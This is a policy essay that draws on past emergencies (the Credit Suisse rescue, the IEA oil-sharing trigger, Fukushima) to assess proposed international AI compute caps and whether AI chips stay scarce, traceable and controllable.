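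Credit Suisse met the legal requirements for capital and liquidity, and it had comfortable liquid reserves in the summer of 2022. But clients had lost faith in it after years of scandals, and digital channels let them withdraw money very fast. By mid-March 2023 it was close to insolvency. The Swiss regulator, FINMA (2023), had a restructuring ready, but it and the other authorities chose a takeover by the rival bank UBS, which they judged faster and less risky. According to Swissinfo, the deal was done in one weekend, and the government used emergency powers and promised billions to cover UBS's potential losses.

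FINMA admits that some measures in the bank's recovery plan, which FINMA had approved, could not be carried out as planned. It now intends to include faster bank runs and more crisis scenarios in its resolution planning. The Expert Group on Banking Stability, which reviewed the case in Switzerland, doubts whether the whole regime for "too big to fail" banks is viable.

The plan was not clearly a failure. UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse protected creditors, and *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle* (Wenger, 2025) reports that a parliamentary inquiry concluded it helped prevent a global financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, also judged the outcome a success, although BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) says the board's review raised the question of why the Swiss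 had not used resolution. Urban Angehrn, then FINMA's chief executive, argued in a FINMA statement of April 2023 that planning had given the authorities options that did not exist ten years earlier. That seems right, since it is easier to negotiate over a weekend when there is an alternative. But Switzerland can't repeat the takeover if UBS fails because, as finews.asia's *Financial Market Experts Want Finma to Have More Power* points out, no other large Swiss bank is left to buy it.

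### The 7% trigger

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is the closest precedent for an AI law that takes effect at a measured threshold. Oil-importing states founded it in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. Its treaty required members to hold emergency stocks, at first enough to replace 60 days of net imports and later 90. If the agency found that supply had fallen or would fall by at least 7%, members had to restrain demand and share the remaining oil by a fixed formula. According to the IEA's own history, these duties took effect automatically unless a strong majority of the governing board voted otherwise, so no government would have to make a political decision during a panic.

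The Iranian revolution tested the scheme in 1979. Estimates of the fall in world oil output range from about 3% to 7%, with the higher figure coming from the World Economic Forum's *The 1973 energy crisis sparked the idea for establishing the IEA* (2022). The oil price nearly doubled in a year. Panic buying caused much of the harm, although the scheme's designers had assumed that the harm would depend on how much oil was lost.

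Sweden formally asked the agency to act. The IEA's history acknowledges that the formal conditions for sharing existed, but says members found other solutions. A journalist's account for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, based on IEA memoranda, says oil companies declined to send Sweden enough oil until its government substantially relaxed price controls. The treaty between governments had depended on companies that did not want to sell at a loss. A 1981 report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found the same weakness, noting that the scheme had no comprehensive way to settle price disputes. It also found errors in the scheme's data and misleading figures for emergency stocks.

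By the mid-1990s, members still had not activated the sharing system. They had given themselves ways to release stocks by agreement, without waiting for a 7% loss. These looked weak at first. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, an Oil & Gas Journal editorial, *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990), mocked the agency for hunting for an oil shortage and finding none. But by January the IEA had a contingency plan for war. According to an IEA factsheet, the agency activated the plan on January 17, 1991, as the fighting began, to make 2.5 million barrels a day available. The plan worked under stress in the sense that members used it when the war they had written it for began. It is harder to say how much it helped, because oil prices fell by about a third that same day on news of the coalition's early success.

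The largest test came in 2026, when war in Iran nearly stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The strait normally carries about 20 million barrels of oil a day, which the IEA puts at around 20% of world consumption. On March 11, the IEA's 32 members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels, the most in the agency's history. By May, Gulf producers had shut in more than 14 million barrels a day, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace* (2026). The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes stock releases as a matter of judgement. The agency's staff estimate the lost supply, commercial stocks and spare production capacity, then recommend whether to act, normally within a couple of days.

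The 400 million barrels would replace about four weeks of supply lost at 14 million barrels a day, but members spread the release over many months. Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reports that they had released about 330 million barrels by October 15 and agreed to speed up the release of about 100 million more. By then diesel was the urgent problem. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) describes record prices in many markets, partly because the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries, and crude oil reserves are of little use without refineries to process them.

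The stocks helped, but so did luck. In its analysis of the shock, the IEA also credits a large existing surplus in the oil market, alternative export routes and a surge in American exports. The oil can be released only once. A US federal watchdog has warned that the American reserve is ageing, is shrinking and has no target size, according to Occhino's *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (2026).

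### Are some plans only meant to reassure?

The American sociologist Lee Clarke took a less charitable view of emergency planning in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He studied plans for cleaning up enormous oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a reactor accident, and protecting Americans in a nuclear war. Planners had little or no relevant experience of success at any of these. They made the task look manageable by likening it to something familiar, such as a small spill or an ordinary evacuation. Clarke calls the resulting plans "fantasy documents" and argues that they serve mainly to convince regulators, the public and sometimes the organisation itself that somebody has the danger under control. This can do harm if it makes people more willing to accept the danger.

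Parts of the British case fit this well. The World Health Organization and a 2019 international ranking both gave ministers reason to think the country was well prepared. The inquiry observes that if anyone had asked "prepared for what?", the only answer would have been that Britain was prepared to carry out the 2011 strategy. The government's post-pandemic Resilience Framework of 2022 may be another example, since it promises to "consider a range of options" and sets deadlines as late as 2030.

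However, some emergency plans have real resources behind the reassurance they offer, unlike fantasy documents. The IEA says openly that its oil stocks can calm markets even when nobody releases them. They can do this because traders know the oil exists.

The usual reply to Clarke is that even a wrong plan is worth making, because the people who make it get to know each other and learn routines that they can use in a different emergency. Eisenhower said that plans are worthless but planning is everything. Some cases support this. TEPCO's staff got out safely because they had practised. The IEA's data system, trained staff and stocks were built for a sharing scheme that members never activated in its first two decades, but they were available for the improvised releases. The restructuring that FINMA prepared but did not use gave it a fallback.

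But Japan rehearsed the transfer of authority every year, and the transfer still did not happen in the real emergency. Practice seems to have helped most with simple, physical tasks done by the same people who had practised them. It helped much less with decisions by a prime minister who was asking officials on the night what the law said. A wrong plan can also mislead the people who rely on it. The inquiry thinks the 2011 strategy misled the whole British system by treating mass infection as inevitable.

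### What four cases can support

Governments hold inquiries after disasters but seldom after emergencies that went smoothly, so the best-documented cases lean heavily towards failure. These four are also famous because their plans went wrong, so they can't show how often plans fail. It also isn't always clear what counts as failure, as the Swiss takeover shows. The cases are more useful for disproving confident claims, such as the claim that officials will use a plan because they have approved and rehearsed it. They also show ways a plan can go wrong, which drafters can check for in other plans.

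Common-cause failure is unmistakable only at Fukushima. In the other three cases the institutions were mostly intact, but the people in charge preferred to do something else. A list of the assumptions behind AI proposals can easily cover chips, agencies and allies but leave out the assumption that a president will want to use the measure. Authority also tended to move upwards, from the off-site centre to Kan's office and from the health department to Downing Street. The same may happen to emergency powers that a statute gives to a department.

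Numerical thresholds also worked badly. Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements while its customers were leaving, and the 7% trigger measured lost oil supply when much of the damage came from rising prices. An AI law that takes effect at a set number of computing operations or deaths could likewise fail to activate in a crisis. Leaving the decision to officials instead would sacrifice the speed that an automatic trigger is meant to provide.

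People most readily reused things that were already in place and didn't depend on one scenario, such as oil in tanks, an earthquake-proof building, and a video link. Written procedures did worse, with the 1991 oil plan as the main exception. Most AI emergency proposals drafted so far consist of written procedures.

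## What does a compute cap assume about measuring and limiting AI training?

Like the 7% rule for oil, a compute cap uses a number as a proxy for something harder to measure. The cap is meant to prevent a dangerous AI system, but it limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train one. It works only if the number of operations tracks how dangerous a system is, officials can count the operations, and large training runs need facilities large enough to notice. It also assumes that the dangerous system does not exist yet, which is a demanding assumption for a measure meant for use after an AI disaster.

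### What the MIRI draft would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is MIRI's draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For models that already existed when the agreement took effect, it would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

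This cap is low compared with recent training runs. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap low because nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear, and because they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms.

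The draft also limits hardware, because a ban on large training runs would do little if nobody monitored the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, and states would have 120 days to find such clusters and move them into one. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The threshold is a compromise, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that it is twice the number of chips the book had called clearly safe.

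Better methods would let people do more with the same compute, so the draft restricts research too. The restrictions cover research on training general-purpose models more efficiently, spreading a training run over many sites, and improving AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which must stop. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

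The head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

### Two other caps

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ceiling of 10^24 two years earlier, with regulation starting at 10^21. Unlike the MIRI draft, it would require states to ban the possession and use of any system above the ceiling, as well as its development. A government that signed in 2023 would have had to switch off OpenAI's GPT-4, which took more than 10^25 to train, whereas the MIRI draft would leave it running.

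Miotti would also require states to write and rehearse emergency plans for stopping a training run as it crosses the ceiling, or for cutting off access to a model. The MIRI articles don't require this. They would be better if they did, because at Fukushima practice helped most with simple physical tasks, and stopping a training run is close to one.

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping all the compute that contributes to any AI output at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher. It would also limit a running system to 10^20 operations a second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. Developers would report anything above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 operations a second. The caps are meant to prevent runaway superintelligence, and Aguirre leaves weaker systems to liability law and licensing.

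Aguirre picked a cap of 10^27 because it was more than anyone had used. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer gets from 10^26 to 10^27 in about 17 months, so the biggest runs may already be close to the cap.

A "compute cap" can therefore mean rolling training back below its 2025 level or stopping it roughly where it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that only four include any thresholds. A government imposing a cap in an emergency would still have to choose a threshold, and the proposed ones differ by a factor of a thousand.

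### How long would sixteen chips take?

A cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could still train something, if slowly. The time it needs is

time = F ÷ (N × s × u)

where F is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, s the top speed of each chip, and u the utilisation, meaning the share of that speed the run gets in practice.

Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and a compact number format called FP8, in which an H100 does about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen chips then do 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster of that size would need about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years, to reach the ban's ceiling of 10^24 operations. In the 16-bit format that the draft uses to define an H100-equivalent, the chips run at half that speed and would need four years.

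The suggested timetable for finding larger clusters follows the same logic. A thousand H100s could reach the ceiling in 12 days, and authorities are supposed to be monitoring every cluster of that size by day 10. A hundred H100s could reach it in 117 days, and the deadline for monitoring clusters of that size is day 100. The timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters, although the treaty article gives states 120 days for everything.

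These sums hold for the algorithms of mid-2025. Suppose that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, sixteen chips can match the original 10^24 run in

2 years ÷ r^t

Scher and colleagues use r = 3, from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. Barnett also worked on the MIRI draft, so this wider range does not come from a hostile critic.

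| Yearly fall in compute needed | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3× | 2 years | 8 months | 12 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 6× | 2 years | 4 months | 3 weeks | 3 days |
| 60× | 2 years | 12 days | 5 hours | 5 minutes |

The bottom right corner of the table shouldn't be taken literally, but even in the row for threefold progress, the timetable fails after a year. A thousand chips would then need only four days, while the authorities would still be aiming for day 10. To keep the two-year margin, the permitted cluster would have to shrink from sixteen H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and one after two and a half. According to MIRI's summary, one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a one-chip limit would be uncomfortably close to the capacity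 of people's home computers.

The two-year figure also slightly overstates the time needed on the first day. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the owner of sixteen chips could wait a year, train for eight months, and finish four months before someone who started immediately.

This matters a great deal for a policy drafted in advance and held until a crisis. At threefold progress, a training run at the ceiling now achieves what took about 4 × 10^24 operations in August 2025, sixteen months ago. Roughly that many went into DeepSeek-R1, a model that the ceiling would have forbidden.

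### Does more compute mean more danger?

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas anyone with access to the chips can count operations. Aguirre also acknowledges that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

Training compute works as a rough way to sort models by risk. When Scher and colleagues wrote, models trained with around 10^22 operations had looked harmless, and the models that worried people had used far more. But the relation between compute and ability keeps changing, and nobody knows how fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on a common scale of ability and estimates how much more ability developers get each year from the same training compute. The estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units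 a year, with a median of about 0.4. So wide a range would give very little help to an official deciding how far to lower a cap each year.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress at the usual rate, and a similar jump could come with little warning.

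Some evidence favours the cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may come from growing training runs rather than a steady flow of new ideas. By its extrapolations, two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to transformers, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more at larger scale.

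If that is right, a cap that froze the size of training runs would also slow the progress that erodes the cap. A crash in AI investment would have the same effect. But the numbers rest on extrapolation, and they stop in 2023, before developers began to get large gains from training models to reason.

### Can anyone count the compute?

When Miotti wrote, most of the compute used to train a leading model went into pre-training, the long stage in which the model learns to predict text, and this compute was fairly easy to add up. Developers now use much more compute than they did then for reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains the model on graded tasks. Much of it goes into generating the model's attempts at those tasks, which is the same work the chips do when the model answers a customer.

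The MIRI draft clearly counts reinforcement learning as training, but this rule is harder to enforce than to define. Inspectors would have to tell whether chips are training a model or only running one. Scher and colleagues point out that training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster connections between chips than running models does, so inspectors could require cables that are too slow for training. This approach looks good for pre-training but is probably weaker for reinforcement learning, because much of that work consists of running the model.

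Another difficulty is distillation, in which a small model learns from text that a larger one has written. The small model may take little compute to train and still pick up much of the large one's ability. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* count every computation that could have changed an output, back to the last point where a human made a significant change, so the small model's total includes the larger model's training. The MIRI draft counts processes that adjust a model's parameters, which doesn't clearly include generating training text, although inspectors could refuse a method of generating data that was not on the approved list. The *Appendixes* rule is more complete, but it needs records for every model that a new one was derived from. A developer who starts from somebody else's open-weight model may not have them.

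Using more compute after training, by letting a model work longer on a problem, can make the model more capable. A training cap doesn't limit this use of compute. Aguirre's speed limit does, but the MIRI draft sets no limit on running existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that the draft relies on large training runs remaining the main route to stronger AI.

In partial defence, Barnett argues that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses an enormous amount of compute for inference, it will need a large cluster, and the agreement already requires monitoring of large clusters. That is reasonable, but it fails if a moderate increase in inference compute is enough to make a model dangerous.

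### Does a large run need a large site?

Much of the appeal of a compute cap is that large data centres are easy to find, but developers can split a training run between sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, gives the example of splitting a run that needs 100,000 H100s between twenty data centres with 5,000 each. It guesses that the performance penalty would be bearable. Even a run that cost 30% more would be well within the budget of a state that wanted to cheat. The report bases this on only a cursory look at the research, but later work suggests the same. Barnett notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups both published new work on efficient distributed training in 2026.

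Splitting matters most at the bottom of the scale. Eight clusters of the permitted size would cut the two years to three months if they could work together without any loss of efficiency. Under the MIRI draft's definitions, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits a second join them, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Eight cooperating clusters would therefore break the rules, but enforcement would depend on someone detecting the cooperation.

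Barnett lists several possible responses:

- limit the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed;
- lower the permitted size again;
- ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic;
- set intelligence agencies to find such projects.

Barnett accepts that competent adversaries might evade the traffic checks, and that lowering the size limit makes the search for chips harder and more intrusive. After a cyberattack, the providers and agencies would also be looking for other things.

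### Can research limits and adjustable thresholds save the cap?

Scher and colleagues propose a ban on research reluctantly, writing that such bans are normally a bad idea. They argue that progress comes from both compute and algorithms, so limiting compute alone would let algorithms keep improving. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some restriction on research, and the table above suggests why.

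Monitoring AI researchers may be feasible because the field is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a new approach that needs little compute. An AI system that can do AI research would reduce the value of monitoring people even further.

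All three proposals let officials revise the compute limits. Miotti's treaty requires a conference at least once a year to review the ceiling, and it states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap, or raise it if that proved safe. On paper, the MIRI draft allows the fastest revisions because it includes a thirty-day emergency power. Its technical body would also test models from permitted runs to detect whether the limits were becoming less effective.

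A lower cap helps only if someone can enforce it. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think finding them may get quite difficult below 100. Lowering the cap can therefore keep up with slow progress for a few years, until the permitted cluster is too small to police, but not with a sudden jump. Aguirre also warns that if compute needs fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, as they once did in image recognition, a cap would not stay useful for very long. The case for a cap would then be that it gives people more time.

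The two MIRI texts differ slightly on what happens if the agency doesn't reply, and in a crisis that could matter more than any of the numbers. In the earlier version, a medium-sized training run may go ahead after thirty days without a reply. In the November 2025 version, nothing may start without written approval. If a disaster put the inspectors out of action, developers could begin their runs a month later under the earlier text but would have to wait under the newer one.

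### When the dangerous model already exists

Scher and colleagues say the halt has to come before a dangerous system exists, because afterwards governments would also need to control the running of models. In August 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption may well be the first in the draft to have failed. A year later, Barnett counted the race to automate AI research among the trends that could remove the option of restraint.

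Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. By Barnett's figures, a model that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training can run on a few. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each, have 1.28 terabytes in total, so a cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored could hold such a model.

The same cluster could also modify it. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen H100s would reach the 10^23 limit on further training in about ten weeks. The training would need permission after the first week, but nobody would be on site to check for it.

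Deleting the model doesn't solve the problem either, because training a large model creates copies on many chips and developers save more along the way. A government might destroy them all and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and recommends, as a minimum, monitoring what the developer runs and watching for stolen copies. If the weights are already public, these measures come too late. Miotti's ban on possession would make the copies illegal, but someone would still have to find them. By mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them open-weight.

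A cap on training doesn't restrain models that already exist, and how much that matters depends on the crisis. A blockade of Taiwan or a crash in AI investment needn't involve a dangerous model, so a cap adopted then could still come in time. After a contained loss-of-control incident, the model exists but may be far from able to cause a catastrophe, and a cap could stop its developer from training a stronger one. After a destructive attack with an open-weight model, or the discovery that a rival has a dangerous model, the cap would restrain the next model but leave the one that caused the alarm in use. Scher and colleagues treat this as a reason to act early, and it is a good reason not to wait for a disaster to get the cap adopted.

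## Would AI chips still be scarce, traceable and controllable?

A compute cap works only if governments can find the AI chips that already exist and keep new ones away from anyone who breaks the rules. This is easier for AI chips than for most goods, because a few companies dominate every stage of making them. But much of the work takes place in Taiwan, which China claims, so a war there could stop most production.

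### From silicon wafer to data centre

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Memory makers also buy them. S&P Global (2026) connects an investment in EUV by the South Korean memory company SK Hynix with competition to supply AI data centres.

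Chip factories, known as fabs, use these machines to make processors. A fab that makes chips for other companies is called a foundry. By Counterpoint Research's count, the Taiwanese company TSMC had 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, Samsung of South Korea had 6.4%, and SMIC of China came third. These shares cover all kinds of chips and depend on which companies the analyst includes. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, also counts companies that make their own designs, and expects TSMC to have 44% of that wider market this year. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of world production of the most advanced processors at 62%.

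An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies supply practically all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18% (SamMobile, 2026). Packaging then joins the processor and the memory on a shared base. TSMC leads this stage as well, with a method it calls CoWoS. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its capacity target to 125,000 wafers a month.

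Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* breaks AI chips down into these three ingredients. (Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on the industry.) The scarcest ingredient sets the limit on output:

chips made ≤ the smallest of W ÷ w, M ÷ m and P ÷ p

where W, M and P are the year's supplies of processor wafers, memory and packaging, and w, m and p are the amounts that one chip uses. If there are wafers for 10 million chips, packaging for 8 million and memory for 5 million, the industry can make 5 million. This is why cutting off one stage, a chokepoint, can be enough to stop production, and why a new fab in Arizona is little help if the packaging still happens in Taiwan.

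Most AI chip designers don't own fabs. The largest, Nvidia, is American and has over 80% of the market for AI processors, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). Google is a serious rival. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 TPUs, which together have as much computing power as 2 million H100s.

Data centres are at the end of the chain. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter.

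### What drafters take from this

Emergency proposals draw three assumptions from the supply chain, often without stating them:

- A few companies supply the chips, so a government can control the chips by controlling those companies.
- Governments know where the existing chips are, or could find out quickly.
- Governments can cut off the flow of new chips to anyone who breaks the rules.

The evidence supports the first assumption. TSMC's share of the foundry market rose to 75% after two quarters at 73%. But the companies are spread over several countries, and no single government controls them all. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 137 positions and warn that neither hosting a factory nor being home to its owner gives a government control by itself. TSMC's Arizona plant, for example, is in the United States but has a Taiwanese owner.

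New fabs are spreading advanced production a little. Intel and Samsung both had chips from their newest "2nm" processes on the market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026*. *Geopolitics*, an unsigned overview from June 2026, forecasts that TSMC's Arizona plant will produce 80% more in 2026 than in 2025 and reach 2nm by 2028. These plants would be valuable in a war over Taiwan, but they hardly weaken the chokepoint as a means of control, because the added suppliers are in the United States and South Korea.

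### How well does anyone know the stock?

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. MUFG reproduces older estimates of 75% and 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that figures for Chinese computing clusters are a lower bound because they count only verified systems.

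Smuggling accounts for a good part of the uncertainty. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions from the start. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. The low end is well supported, since indictments and press investigations already account for nearly 300,000.

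These 660,000 chips are only about 3% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022, but that is still a lot for anyone trying to enforce a low compute cap. They would fill about 41,000 clusters of sixteen chips, a size that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

The criminal cases show why counting chips is hard. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro with diverting at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China (Choudhury, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, 2026). On December 8 they added a Chinese executive who allegedly acted for the company Megaspeed (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the group sent the real servers to China and then showed American inspectors replicas (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips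 to China*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on this. If it is true, an inspector can count the right number of servers in a data centre even when the chips are gone.

Smugglers also use more ordinary methods, such as shell companies and false paperwork. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, compares four federal cases since 2025 and finds both in all of them. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying restricted Nvidia chips inside much larger contracts. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

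Knowing where a chip is doesn't always reveal who is using it. Chinese companies can legally rent American chips through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates that they rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. If cloud providers track the true figure, they don't publish it.

The second assumption is fairly safe for most of the stock, though. An official with complete lists from five American companies would know where about 70% of the world's AI compute is. The rest is harder to locate, and a low cap has to cover it too.

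### Could chips prove where they are?

A chip's location can be checked by timing a signal. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the server measures the delay. Because nothing travels faster than light, the chip can't be farther away than

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of it. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it travel faster than light. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another device could answer in its place. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s.

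The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would put tracking into law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could require timed signals, but it could choose periodic audits instead. Rehman objects that these audits needn't be a surprise, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The alleged replica servers suggest that this is a real problem.

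Industry has fought the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also objects that built-in tracking would give attackers a new way into the chips. This objection deserves some weight in a plan for crises that may begin with hacking.

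*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Banks's website, reports that by July 2026 the bill was one of three chip measures heading for the Senate's annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed it on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress may therefore pass it without any crisis.

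The law would be of limited help to an emergency plan. It deals with exports, so it leaves out chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. Chips smuggled before the rule took effect would have no working tracker. A chip also has to be online to reply, so a missing reply could mean that somebody has smuggled the chip, unplugged it, or lost their internet connection. After a large cyberattack, chips belonging to thousands of honest owners would stop replying at once. The plan therefore needs a fallback that works without a network, such as recent paper records or people willing to share what they know. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

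### How long will the chokepoints last?

An emergency policy may be drafted years before a crisis, so it matters whether China will soon make its own chips in quantity. In an analysis updated in September 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, that share could fall to around 1% by 2028, even if Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's would grow faster. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

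American export policy could change China's supply of AI chips faster than Huawei can. IFP, a Washington think tank, forecast that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of one weaker Nvidia chip, the B30A, the ratio would fall below four. Washington has since licensed some exports of a different chip, the H200, but China has been slow to take them. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so these chips have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

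People who expect the chokepoints to erode point to how quickly China is moving. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, reports that the company is developing its own memory and exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (Counterpoint Research) shows that CXMT, China's main memory maker, went from 4% to 10% of the world market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, in the year to mid-2026. SMIC's revenue reached a record in the third quarter.

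This growth is from a low base, and not all of it is in AI chips, since SMIC's revenue includes plenty of ordinary ones. Huawei also admits that its supply can't keep up with demand. The memory figures are more worrying for anyone relying on the chokepoint. HBM is stacked DRAM, so a company that gets good at DRAM is partway to making HBM, and Epoch AI's forecast of 1% holds only if China can't get enough HBM. The chokepoints will probably still hold in 2028 unless China can get enough, so policy drafters could track how much HBM CXMT produces.

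### If Taiwan stops making chips

A war in 2026 has already tested the supply chain. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI computing, though it could slow data centre construction. Six months later the foundries were busier than ever, and the foundry market had grown 13% on the previous quarter. A war over Taiwan would hit the chip factories themselves, and dependence on them is growing. AI hardware has made Taiwan a larger supplier of goods to the United States than mainland China, according to Thailand Business News' *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (2026).

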